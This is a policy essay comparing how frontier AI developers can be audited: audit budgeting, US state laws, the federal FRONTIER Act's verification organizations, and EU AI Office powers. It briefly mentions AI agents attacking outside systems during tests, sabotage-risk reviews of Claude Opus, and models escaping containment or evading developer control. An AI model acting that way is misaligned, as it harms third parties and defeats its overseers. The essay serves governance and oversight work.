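A hypothetical examiner has $1.2 million to review a developer with a public chatbot and a more capable research model that only its staff use. At $20,000 per auditor per week, that pays for 60 weeks of work, which several auditors could share. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, the same money would buy about one AAL-2 audit or two to four AAL-1 audits.

The examiner could spread the 60 weeks across the whole company or concentrate on three of the eight safety practices:

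| Weeks spent on | Whole-company audit | Three deep reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Listing all models and tracing computing use | 12 | 0 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 6 | 18 |
| Safeguards against misuse | 6 | 18 |
| Model-weight security | 6 | 18 |
| The other five practices together | 30 | 6 |

Suppose the developer has two serious flaws: its research model is missing from the official list of models, and staff can use that model with hardly any restrictions. The whole-company auditors notice that the listed models account for only 80% of the company's computing use, ask about the rest and find the research model. The deep reviewers start from the official list, so they never learn that the research model exists.

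The other flaw is an old software account that can copy the model weights by going through three other systems. A specialist needs ten weeks to trace that route. The whole-company auditors miss it because they stop after six weeks, while the deep reviewers have more than ten weeks and find it.

Whether an examiner would find more serious flaws through a whole-company audit or three deep reviews depends on what the examiner already knows. Suppose an examiner who spends six weeks on a practice has a 40% chance of finding a serious flaw if there is one. The chance is 80% with eighteen weeks and 5% with about a week of reading. If each of the company's eight practices has a 25% chance of a serious flaw, an examiner who spends six weeks on each will find 8 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.8 flaws on average. An examiner who spends eighteen weeks on each of three practices and about a week reading about each of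 the other five will find 3 × 0.25 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.66.

If the examiner has good reason to think that the three chosen practices each have a 50% chance of a flaw and the others only 10%, the deep reviews find 1.23 flaws on average and the whole-company audit still finds 0.8. These figures leave out anything the auditors learn by tracing computing use, so they understate the value of the broader audit. They also depend on the examiner's suspicions being correct, and an examiner who has never reviewed the company as a whole has little basis for them.

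Breadth would look worse if an auditor could do little more in six weeks than read the documents. If the chance of finding a flaw in that time were 15% instead of 40%, the whole-company audit would find only 0.3 flaws on average when all practices are equally suspect. There is some reason to worry about this. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, says that widening an evaluation from a model to a system, and then to several interacting systems, adds many sources of variation to the result. The broader measurement may be more relevant to the company's real risk but harder to interpret.

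### Objections and replies

For the largest developers, fees are probably the smaller part of the cost of a review. Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to take time from managers, employees and lawyers, and note that some of this cost is the same however small the review is. This burdens small companies most. They suggest appointing one employee to handle requests and doing an internal review first to fix obvious problems. This would save money, but outside examiners would learn less about how the company normally behaves. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to make audits cheaper, but say auditors may spend the savings on more thorough checks as the stakes rise.

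Auditors with access to confidential information could leak it. Homewood and colleagues cite research that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The count includes third parties other than reviewers and doesn't give the total number of engagements, so it can't be used to estimate the risk of a single audit. Homewood and colleagues propose safeguards familiar from banking and defence: reading rooms on company premises, narrow permissions for each reviewer, and a record of every file opened. Brundage and colleagues also point to software that lets outsiders test a model inside a sealed computing environment. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

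Tight control of information can make interviews less useful. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves if they fear retaliation or don't know what their confidentiality agreements allow. They recommend anonymous surveys, private interviews and clear instructions about what staff may tell reviewers. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and OpenAI disputed a public account by one of them. Whoever is right, colleagues who hear about such a case may be less willing to speak freely to an auditor.

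There are also few auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide evaluate frontier AI safety full time. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, Apollo Research had 15 to 20, and the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. Brundage and colleagues think these organisations and their networks could probably provide broad coverage at the lower levels, but not at the highest ones. The imagined 60-week audit supports their view of the lower levels, since reviewing six developers a year would take 360 weeks of work, or about eight full-time auditors. The mix of skills is harder to supply. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four high on compliance work but low on AI expertise, and find the reverse for evaluation firms. They propose combining the two, though this risks leaving nobody responsible for the result.

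The hardest objection to answer is that the company chooses and pays its own auditor. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind two new laws on AI evaluators, calls such contracts a possible conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues cite the energy company Enron as a warning. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for consulting. Homewood and colleagues reply that audit firms also have a reputation to protect, but that incentive did not prevent Andersen's failures at Enron.

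Paying auditors the same fee whatever they find helps only partly, because a critical auditor may still lose the next contract or access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of funding, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator and an industry-wide levy. They found little evidence on how well these alternatives work and did not yet recommend any, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026. For AAL-3, they require the money to come from someone other than the audited company.

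Changing who pays won't settle every dispute about independence. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to the effective altruism movement, which has long promoted work on AI risk. Auditors who spend years at one company may also grow too friendly with its staff. In Krywko's article, Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, calls a plan to place evaluators among Anthropic's employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". AAL-3 would involve similarly long engagements. Brundage and colleagues propose using several auditors and having an oversight body inspect their work, but this would require more of the people already in short supply.

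### Audits carried out so far

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues put the most advanced existing practice at AAL-1. They say one of the first audits at that level was METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR examined Anthropic's reasoning, test results and descriptions of safeguards. It also saw an unredacted version of a relevant safety document, so it could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. This went further than running capability tests, but METR still depended largely on evidence Anthropic supplied.

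OpenAI tried something similar with gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released publicly. Outside reviewers recommended changes to drafts of its risk assessment, which examined whether further training could make the model more dangerous. METR's later analysis of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also used private statements from the company about how capable it expected future models to be. Brundage and colleagues see that as a step towards assessing a whole company. They knew of only one staff interview across the deeper pilots with METR and Apollo Research, whereas AAL-2 calls for interviews across safety, security, policy and product teams.

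They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 if companies invested in protecting secrets and standardising methods. In September, after AI agents had attacked outside systems during tests, Anthropic promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. Krywko reports that the evaluators would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish their findings, subject to redactions for security, legal privilege and trade secrets. OpenAI endorsed the idea, and in October CNBC reported that OpenAI was still finalising contracts with outside assessors.

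If the companies keep these promises, the evaluators' access could be closer to AAL-3 than to AAL-1. To reach AAL-3, though, the evaluators would also need to be paid by someone other than the company and have authority to examine any part of it. CNBC described funding, access and reporting lines as unsettled. California has asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should require such evaluators and whether it should set standards for an adequate audit.

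## American laws and bills on auditing AI developers

On 18 November 2026, California's experts recommended that the state set baseline safety standards for AI companies and require independent verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Most of this would require legislation. As of 4 December 2026, no American law in force required a frontier developer to hire an outside auditor. Illinois has passed a law that will require this from 2028. A bill in Congress would go further by having licensed assessors judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough.

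### Three state laws built on the developer's own promises

California's SB 53 replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Critics had objected to SB 1047's new liability for harm caused by AI and its requirement that developers build in a way to shut models down. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, describe SB 53 as a lighter law whose details companies can fill in as they establish good practice.

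SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), they must also send the California Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

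California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but no outsider routinely checks compliance, and the state relies largely on employees to notice violations. SB 53 protects staff who report them, and Kodama and Chen note that large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Employees see far more than a visiting auditor would. But they can report only what they recognise as wrong, so they won't report an open connection in a test environment if nobody has spotted it.

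New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to SB 53, but with more detailed frameworks required and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Accounts of its audit rules conflict. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York requires a single independent audit when a developer becomes large enough for the law to cover it. But Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, a legal comparison of the three states, describes Illinois's requirement for third-party audits as the first. Kodama and Chen don't mention an audit in New York either, so it is doubtful that the state requires one.

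Illinois's SB 315 became law on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, large developers must pay for a yearly audit of whether they comply with their frameworks. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general will receive the full report, and the public will receive a redacted summary, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. A ban on material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk or compliance starts on 1 January 2027.

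Other states may copy this design. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes published frameworks as a point of emerging consensus and mentions similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers outside review in the most detail. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. The bill went to two House committees, and there was no sign of a vote in either by 4 December.

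The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and sort developers into three tiers. Each tier carries the duties of the ones below it:

| Tier | Threshold | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over the past three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a framework; pay for a yearly compliance audit; report regularly on risks from internal use |
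| Very large frontier developer | Over the past three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed IVO for continuing assessment of adequacy |

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion without reaching the top tier, because a developer must pass both the revenue and the spending threshold. King would put a company in the top tier if it passed either one. A company that had spent $12 billion but earned only $40 million would miss even the middle tier, so it would need neither a framework nor an auditor.

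He also objects that the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but never lower it. If better methods let a developer build an equally dangerous model with less computation, the model could fall outside the law.

The state and federal tests would cover different companies. Illinois would require an audit of a developer that earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI development over three years, but the federal bill would not. Only the federal bill would require an audit of a developer that has spent $2 billion on AI development and earned $60 million over three years.

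That difference matters because the bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause is aimed at, though "new" could be read as sparing existing laws. Congress could cancel Illinois's audits before the first one takes place. The states have prepared for federal standards that would leave their laws in place. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three laws let developers meet some state duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards.

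### Which practices each law opens to review

The table shows the deepest routine review each law provides for each of the eight safety practices. "If covered" marks a practice that is not listed as a required topic in the bill or, for the state laws, in the accounts of them. Such a practice is reviewed only if the developer includes it in the framework. The New York column assumes RAISE matches SB 53 wherever Kodama and Chen note no difference.

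| Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, large | FRONTIER Act, very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Published only | Published only | Audited for compliance | Audited for compliance | Assessed for adequacy |
| Safeguards against misuse | Published only | Published only | Audited for compliance | Audited for compliance | Assessed for adequacy |
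| Alignment testing | Published only, if covered | Published only, if covered | Audited for compliance, if covered | Audited for compliance, if covered | Assessed for adequacy |
| Model-weight security | Published only | Published only | Audited for compliance | Audited for compliance | Assessed for adequacy |
| Limits on internal deployment | Reported to government | Reported to government | Audited for compliance, if covered | Audited for compliance | Assessed for adequacy |
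| Containment of training and test environments | Published only, if covered | Published only, if covered | Audited for compliance, if covered | Audited for compliance, if covered | Assessed for adequacy |
| Incident response | Reported to government | Reported to government | Audited for compliance | Audited for compliance | Assessed for adequacy |
| Governance | Published only | Published only | Audited for compliance | Audited for compliance | Assessed for adequacy |

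The laws differ greatly in how deeply they review a developer, but most review all of a developer's practices to about the same depth. The main exceptions are internal deployment and incidents, on which California requires developers to give the state information that the public doesn't get.

Containment has the weakest coverage in the table. The laws treat a model evading its developer's control as a catastrophic risk, which gives developers a reason to write about containment and alignment testing. But a framework could deal with that risk in one sentence, and a compliance auditor would then have only that sentence to check. The last column omits "if covered" because an assessor of adequacy can criticise a framework for what it leaves out.

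### From a yearly audit to continuing assessment

The bill requires a compliance auditor to have demonstrated competence and some experience working with experts in frontier-model safety, but not a licence. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor as much access to its records, systems and staff as the audit reasonably requires, though it may forbid copying or make the auditor read documents on its premises. In the final report, the auditor states whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework and explains any material deviations.

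For the largest developers, an IVO would also assess whether the framework, governance, risk monitoring and response to detected risks are adequate, for internal use as well as public release. The IVO would decide how often to report, but at least every six months, and would send its reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about any recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven to give its opinion of the response. By day 30, the developer would have to send the Under Secretary a summary of the key findings that includes the IVO's opinion.

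If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the IVO has seven days to report that too. This resembles Brundage and colleagues' idea of certificates that become invalid when their assumptions fail, except that someone at the IVO has to notice the change.

Under the bill's unusual definition, safeguards are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If two models had the same badly sealed test environment, which added 5 units of expected harm to each, a model with expected benefits of 20 units could pass, while one with expected benefits of 3 would fail. A very useful model could therefore pass even if its developer had neglected a cheap repair. The definition also requires an IVO to estimate a model's benefits, which people trained to break into computers or test for bioweapon skills have no special ability to do.

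The bill penalises a developer for refusing access or failing to respond to a report, but not for failing to carry out its recommendations. It leaves the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action becomes compulsory. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model's development or use. In less urgent cases, the main pressure on a developer would come from publication of the redacted report until the Under Secretary's rules exist.

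The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and existing developers would have a year to retain an IVO after the first one with spare capacity received its licence. If the rule-writing took the full 180 days, no developer would need an IVO until about 18 months after the bill became law.

### Who decides where to look closely

Neither the states nor the federal bill fixes how an examiner should divide time among practices. The bill splits the decision between three parties:

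| Decision | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer must live up to | The developer's framework, above minimum requirements set by the Under Secretary | The bill's test of benefits against catastrophic risk |
| Which methods to use | The auditor, following generally accepted practice | The IVO, following a plan that the Under Secretary has approved |
| When to review | Every year | The IVO, at least every six months; the Under Secretary can order extra assessments |
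| How deeply to examine each practice | The auditor | The IVO, within its plan and any minimum rules for assessments |

Two of the bill's requirements hint at its priorities. The compliance auditor must provide a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have real power to carry out the framework. The framework must also cover how the developer uses a third party to assess whether a model will exceed its risk thresholds and whether the mitigations work. These requirements encourage closer review of governance, capability testing and safeguards. The bill lists weight security as a topic but doesn't encourage closer review of it, and it doesn't list containment at all.

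"Generally accepted" methods offer compliance auditors little guidance because experts have agreed on few so far. Outside evaluators and AI companies told NPR that evaluation science is far from sufficient to ensure that systems always behave as intended. An auditor who has a familiar checklist for access controls but no established method for judging containment has a reason to spend longer on access controls.

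An IVO's plan could cause problems if it is too precise. The Under Secretary must find every element of the plan adequate before issuing a licence, and an IVO that departs from the plan can lose its licence if the departure materially impairs its work. If the plan promises 18 weeks on weight security and two on containment, a developer that learns of it knows it can neglect containment, as with the announced review in the four-practice example. An IVO could avoid this by writing a random draw into its plan, with a higher chance of selection for the most dangerous practices. The bill doesn't forbid this, and the Under Secretary could require it through the minimum rules for assessments.

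California's SB 53 sends incident reports to a state agency, so the agency will tend to focus on problems that have already occurred and been reported. Even a very dangerous practice would get little attention if nobody detected its failures. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues list how incident reports are sorted among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years, and argue that the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

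### What a self-written standard rewards

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. It also credits the laws with holding developers to their safety commitments. This improves on voluntary frameworks, which a company could ignore without penalty. But once a commitment is enforceable, a company has to consider the possible consequences of breaking it, and its lawyers will want a say in the wording.

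Suppose two developers test dangerous models in a closed environment. One promises to "take appropriate steps to isolate test environments". The other promises to block every outgoing connection and to check the block before each test. The second developer runs 500 tests in a year and forgets the check before five. If each omission counts as a violation, California could fine it up to $5 million, and an Illinois auditor would have five deviations to consider. The first developer never checks anything and probably passes, so the second could avoid these consequences by adopting the first's vaguer wording.

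A promise can also be precise but narrow, covering models that the developer is about to release and leaving out more dangerous research models.

The FRONTIER Act allows fines of up to $1 million per violation and counts each day as a separate violation, so skipping a practice for 100 days could cost a developer $100 million. With the earlier even draw among four practices, that penalty would be enough to make the developer follow practices costing up to $32.5 million, compared with $325,000 for a single violation. The regulator could then spread its deep reviews across more practices. But the larger penalty would also give the developer far more reason to keep its promises vague.

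However, the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year, so vague wording might not qualify. Under the bill, a developer that materially changes its framework would have to publish a justification within 30 days. This would make it harder for developers to weaken their promises as quietly as Zhu found them doing. New York already requires more detail than California, and Singer and colleagues treat the level of detail as another choice open to California.

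Companies write frameworks with the law in mind. Mondaq reports that on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to align with the three states' requirements. That suggests a regulator can get a topic into frameworks by requiring it, which makes the absence of containment from the lists of required topics harder to excuse. Requiring a topic may still not change what engineers do.

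The adequacy assessment should catch empty promises by the largest developers, but companies in the bill's middle tier would face only the compliance audit. King defends this by comparing the two reviews to grading an essay, where checking that a student has answered the question is quick but judging the argument takes work. Reserving the harder review for a few companies makes sense when assessors are scarce. But the tiers depend on money, so a middle-tier company with a model as dangerous as a larger rival's could pass its audit with an empty promise.

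### Private assessors or government staff

King argues for licensed private assessors because rules written into law would soon be out of date, whereas specialists can change their methods as models change. Private organisations might also attract former AI engineers and insurance experts. The idea goes back at least to April 2023, when Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets goals and licensed private regulators compete over how to meet them.

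Competition is the doubtful part of this argument, because a developer choosing its own IVO may avoid strict ones as well as the slow, incompetent or expensive ones King expects it to avoid. King answers that the government can revoke the licence of an IVO that does biased or shoddy work. Under the bill, an IVO can indeed lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy. The threat of lawsuits adds little pressure on IVOs, since the bill protects licensed ones from almost all liability for catastrophes.

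Revocation works only if somebody discovers the IVO's mistake. If a lenient IVO approved weak safeguards and the weakness had a 2% chance of coming to light each year, the IVO would have an 82% chance of keeping its licence for a decade. The regulator can make discovery more likely by ordering another assessment to validate an earlier one, ideally from a different IVO and on practices chosen at random. Lenience would be the safer business strategy without such checks. But if they were very frequent, an IVO might protect itself by listing every weakness it can find, leaving the developer with little idea of which ones matter.

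WTOP News reports that TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to Illinois requiring private actors to make highly subjective determinations. The objection is weaker against a compliance audit than against an adequacy assessment, because a developer can make the audit less subjective by writing more precise promises. Judging whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk remains subjective however carefully anyone drafts the framework.

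Others want the government to do more itself. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK, which supports slowing AI development, argues in CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that companies probably won't take strong enough measures unless government leads. OpenAI supports the bill's independent audits but hasn't endorsed the whole bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warns in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that transparency and verification may be too slow for sudden dangers, and calls for federal experts with emergency powers.

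Government staff don't depend on a developer for their next contract, can compare confidential information from several companies, and can act on what they find. But governments have too few technical evaluators, and a single agency that chooses the wrong method will apply it to every developer. Several independent verification organizations (IVOs) using different methods are less likely to all miss the same problems, although they may copy the first plan approved.

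Licensing IVOs also requires expertise within government, because an Under Secretary who can't judge containment methods can't tell whether an IVO's plan for testing containment is adequate. The bill allows expert panels to advise on licences and gives emergency powers to the Secretary of Commerce. King also wants Congress to invest in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that develops methods for evaluating models. An earlier draft of the legislation would have authorised $100 million a year for the center.

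California's experts, who included Hadfield, want the state to write baseline standards and independent organisations to check that developers meet them. They also want the state to be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. State-written standards would address the problem of developers writing their own promises more directly than the federal bill does for its middle tier. They would also have to remain useful as the technology changes, and King wants to leave the task of writing such standards to specialists.

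### Whether scarce assessors favour incumbents

Illinois requires audits only of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reports that Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few lawyers or none. That objection doesn't fit the law very well, because companies above the revenue threshold can afford lawyers. Under the federal bill, a $1 million audit would equal at most 0.1% of the development spending that puts a company in the middle tier.

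Kudon would have a stronger case if he worried about how the thresholds might change. States could lower them, or investors and customers might start to expect audits from companies that the law exempts.

For a newcomer that enters the top tier, the shortage of assessors is a bigger problem than their price. There are few full-time evaluators, and established developers could sign long contracts with the best of them. Once the federal system was running, a developer entering the top tier would have 90 days to retain an IVO. If every IVO were fully booked for 180 days, the newcomer could face a maximum penalty of $90 million through no fault of its own, while its older rivals carried on as before. To avoid the penalty, it might accept the first assessor available, even a poor one.

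The independence rules make the shortage worse. An IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry, but many of the people who understand frontier models work in that industry or recently did. The bill lets IVOs hire specialist subcontractors, but they must meet the same conflict-of-interest rules. Congress's audit agency would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and any barriers to entry. A simple amendment could also suspend the 90-day deadline while no qualified IVO has room for another client.

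### California's auditor laws and the White House accord

California has begun to regulate auditors before requiring audits. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register, from 1 January 2029 under the original timetable. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at the same company in the previous 12 months. SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for independent verification organizations (IVOs), a term the federal bill uses for compulsory assessors.

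A developer can still decline an audit, though having one may help limit its legal liability for harm. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter that month in favour of standards for independent evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

The White House accord of 29 September is looser still. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, so a company can choose a friendly auditor or a narrow subject without breaking any law. But the companies also promised controls against models entering outside systems. These address containment, which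 the state laws and the federal bill leave to the developer's framework. The companies are due to announce the controls and hire an auditor by the end of 2026, a year before Illinois's audit requirement takes effect.

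## The European Union's review of general-purpose AI developers

The European Union's AI Office can test a developer's models itself instead of relying on an auditor that the developer hires. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and applies the AI Act. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained powers to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these enforcement powers among the strongest that any government has over such companies.

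All these developers must document their models, inform companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. Some models carry what the Act calls systemic risk, which roughly means they match the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that developers of these models must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack.

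The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* supplies much of the detail. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the work on its safety and security chapter. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Following the code gives a developer a recognised way to argue that it complies with the Act, but doesn't prove that it does.

### What a signatory sends

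A signatory gives the AI Office its unredacted safety framework within five business days of approving it. By the time it puts a model on the market, it must also send a Model Report. In this report, the developer argues in detail that the model's risks are acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions under which the argument would fail. It also describes the security measures, gives the test results and includes any available reports by outside evaluators. For each relevant test, it adds at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The Office can therefore check a little of the raw evidence, though the developer draws the samples.

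The developer doesn't need the Office's approval to release the model. If the Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it submits a shorter version first. The developer must update the report when something undermines the report's argument, and usually at least every six months for its most capable models.

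Incident reports have shorter deadlines. A signatory has two days to report that its model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A final report with a root cause analysis is due within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The code also covers containment, which isn't on the American laws' lists of required topics. It calls for developers to keep models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) so that they can't copy themselves out, or to use another method that achieves the same purpose. This provision is about weights leaving the company, so it fits less well when a model stays where it is and attacks an outside website. The code's more general provisions on cyberattacks and loss of control would have to cover that case.

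Developers may also have to submit a Model Report for models they deploy internally. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a developer that builds a model into its own AI system can count as having put the model on the market. The exemption for purely internal processes doesn't extend to models with systemic risk. A developer could therefore have to submit a report on a research model that only its European staff use, though this is less clear if only staff in California use it.

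### From a conversation to a fine

The review is light up to this point, but the Commission can go deeper. Under the Act, it can issue binding requests for information (Article 91), conduct evaluations (Article 92), request corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101).

| Step | What happens | What leads to it |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The Office asks about tests, safeguards and internal procedures | A report, incident or complaint raises a question |
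| Binding request | The developer must supply documents and any other information needed to judge compliance | Dialogue leaves concerns unresolved, or the Commission's scientific panel asks for information |
| Evaluation | The Office, or experts the Commission appoints, test the model | The information is insufficient, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk |
| Corrective measures | The Commission asks the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | An evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, or the Commission considers a restriction necessary |
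| Fine | The developer pays up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer breaks the rules deliberately or negligently, gives misleading answers, or refuses access or a corrective measure |

Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the Office prefers to start with dialogue and may turn to its formal powers if that fails. The Office can also skip steps, and in an emergency the Commission can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a breach.

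Outsiders can also start the process. The scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send the Office a formal alert about a dangerous model if a simple majority agrees. Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025) gives the Office two weeks to process a complete alert. Companies that build on a model can complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). These companies see how a released model behaves but rarely how its developer stores the weights or seals its test environments, so their complaints will probably draw the Office's attention to released models.

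Deep review begins with an evaluation. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators can demand the weights, the source code and access to the computers that host the model. They can get at least as much access as the developer's own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record the evaluators' work. Otherwise, the developer could see which weaknesses the evaluators were looking for and prepare the next model for the same tests.

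However, the depth of review varies by practice. An evaluation under Article 92 examines a model, which suits capability tests, misuse safeguards and alignment testing. None of the four articles mentions interviews with employees or visits to a developer's offices, so for governance the Office may have to rely on documents and whatever managers tell it in a dialogue.

Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation, copyright and legal representation, but oddly it doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties. If documents show that a developer protects its model weights poorly, the Commission apparently can't ask for a specific fix until an evaluation has raised serious concern. It could still fine the developer, restrict the model, or accept the developer's offer to fix the problem and make that commitment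 binding. The last looks like the easiest option for both sides.

The Commission can fine a developer with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The Commission must keep its fines proportionate, however, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel them.

### Rules that make the review lighter

Developers release many small updates, and testing each one in full would take up the time of scarce evaluators. The code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations, so testing ten updates a year for a single risk would take at least 200 business days. The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

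The code therefore lightens the rules for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer makes this judgement itself, separately for each risk, and justifies it in the Model Report. It must meet three conditions:

- It foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, which are quick standard tests. The developer can ignore minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
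- It knows of no difference in the model's design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount, and has no other good reason to think the risk has risen.

A developer that meets the conditions doesn't need independent evaluators to test the new model for that risk, and it doesn't have to give outside researchers free access after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates and the public summary. It must still assess the model and send the Office a report.

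A reference model may never have had a full assessment under the code. Any model on the market before the code came out in July 2025 can be used as a reference if the developer knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. This matters less for new frontier models because they are far more capable than those of early 2025. If a reference model later loses its status, developers that relied on it have six months to find another or do the work they skipped.

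The review is also lighter for small and medium-sized companies, which may put less detail in their reports, give oversight to one board member instead of a committee, and ask the Office for help with outside evaluations. These concessions mostly reduce paperwork. But a small company can build a dangerous model, and the Office would then know less about it than about a similar model from a large company.

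Developers also don't have to follow the code's security measures for a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little. But the exemption also covers the sandbox requirement, which is meant to contain the model. It makes less sense there, because a model that attacks a hospital's computers from a test environment does the same damage whether or not a better model is free online.

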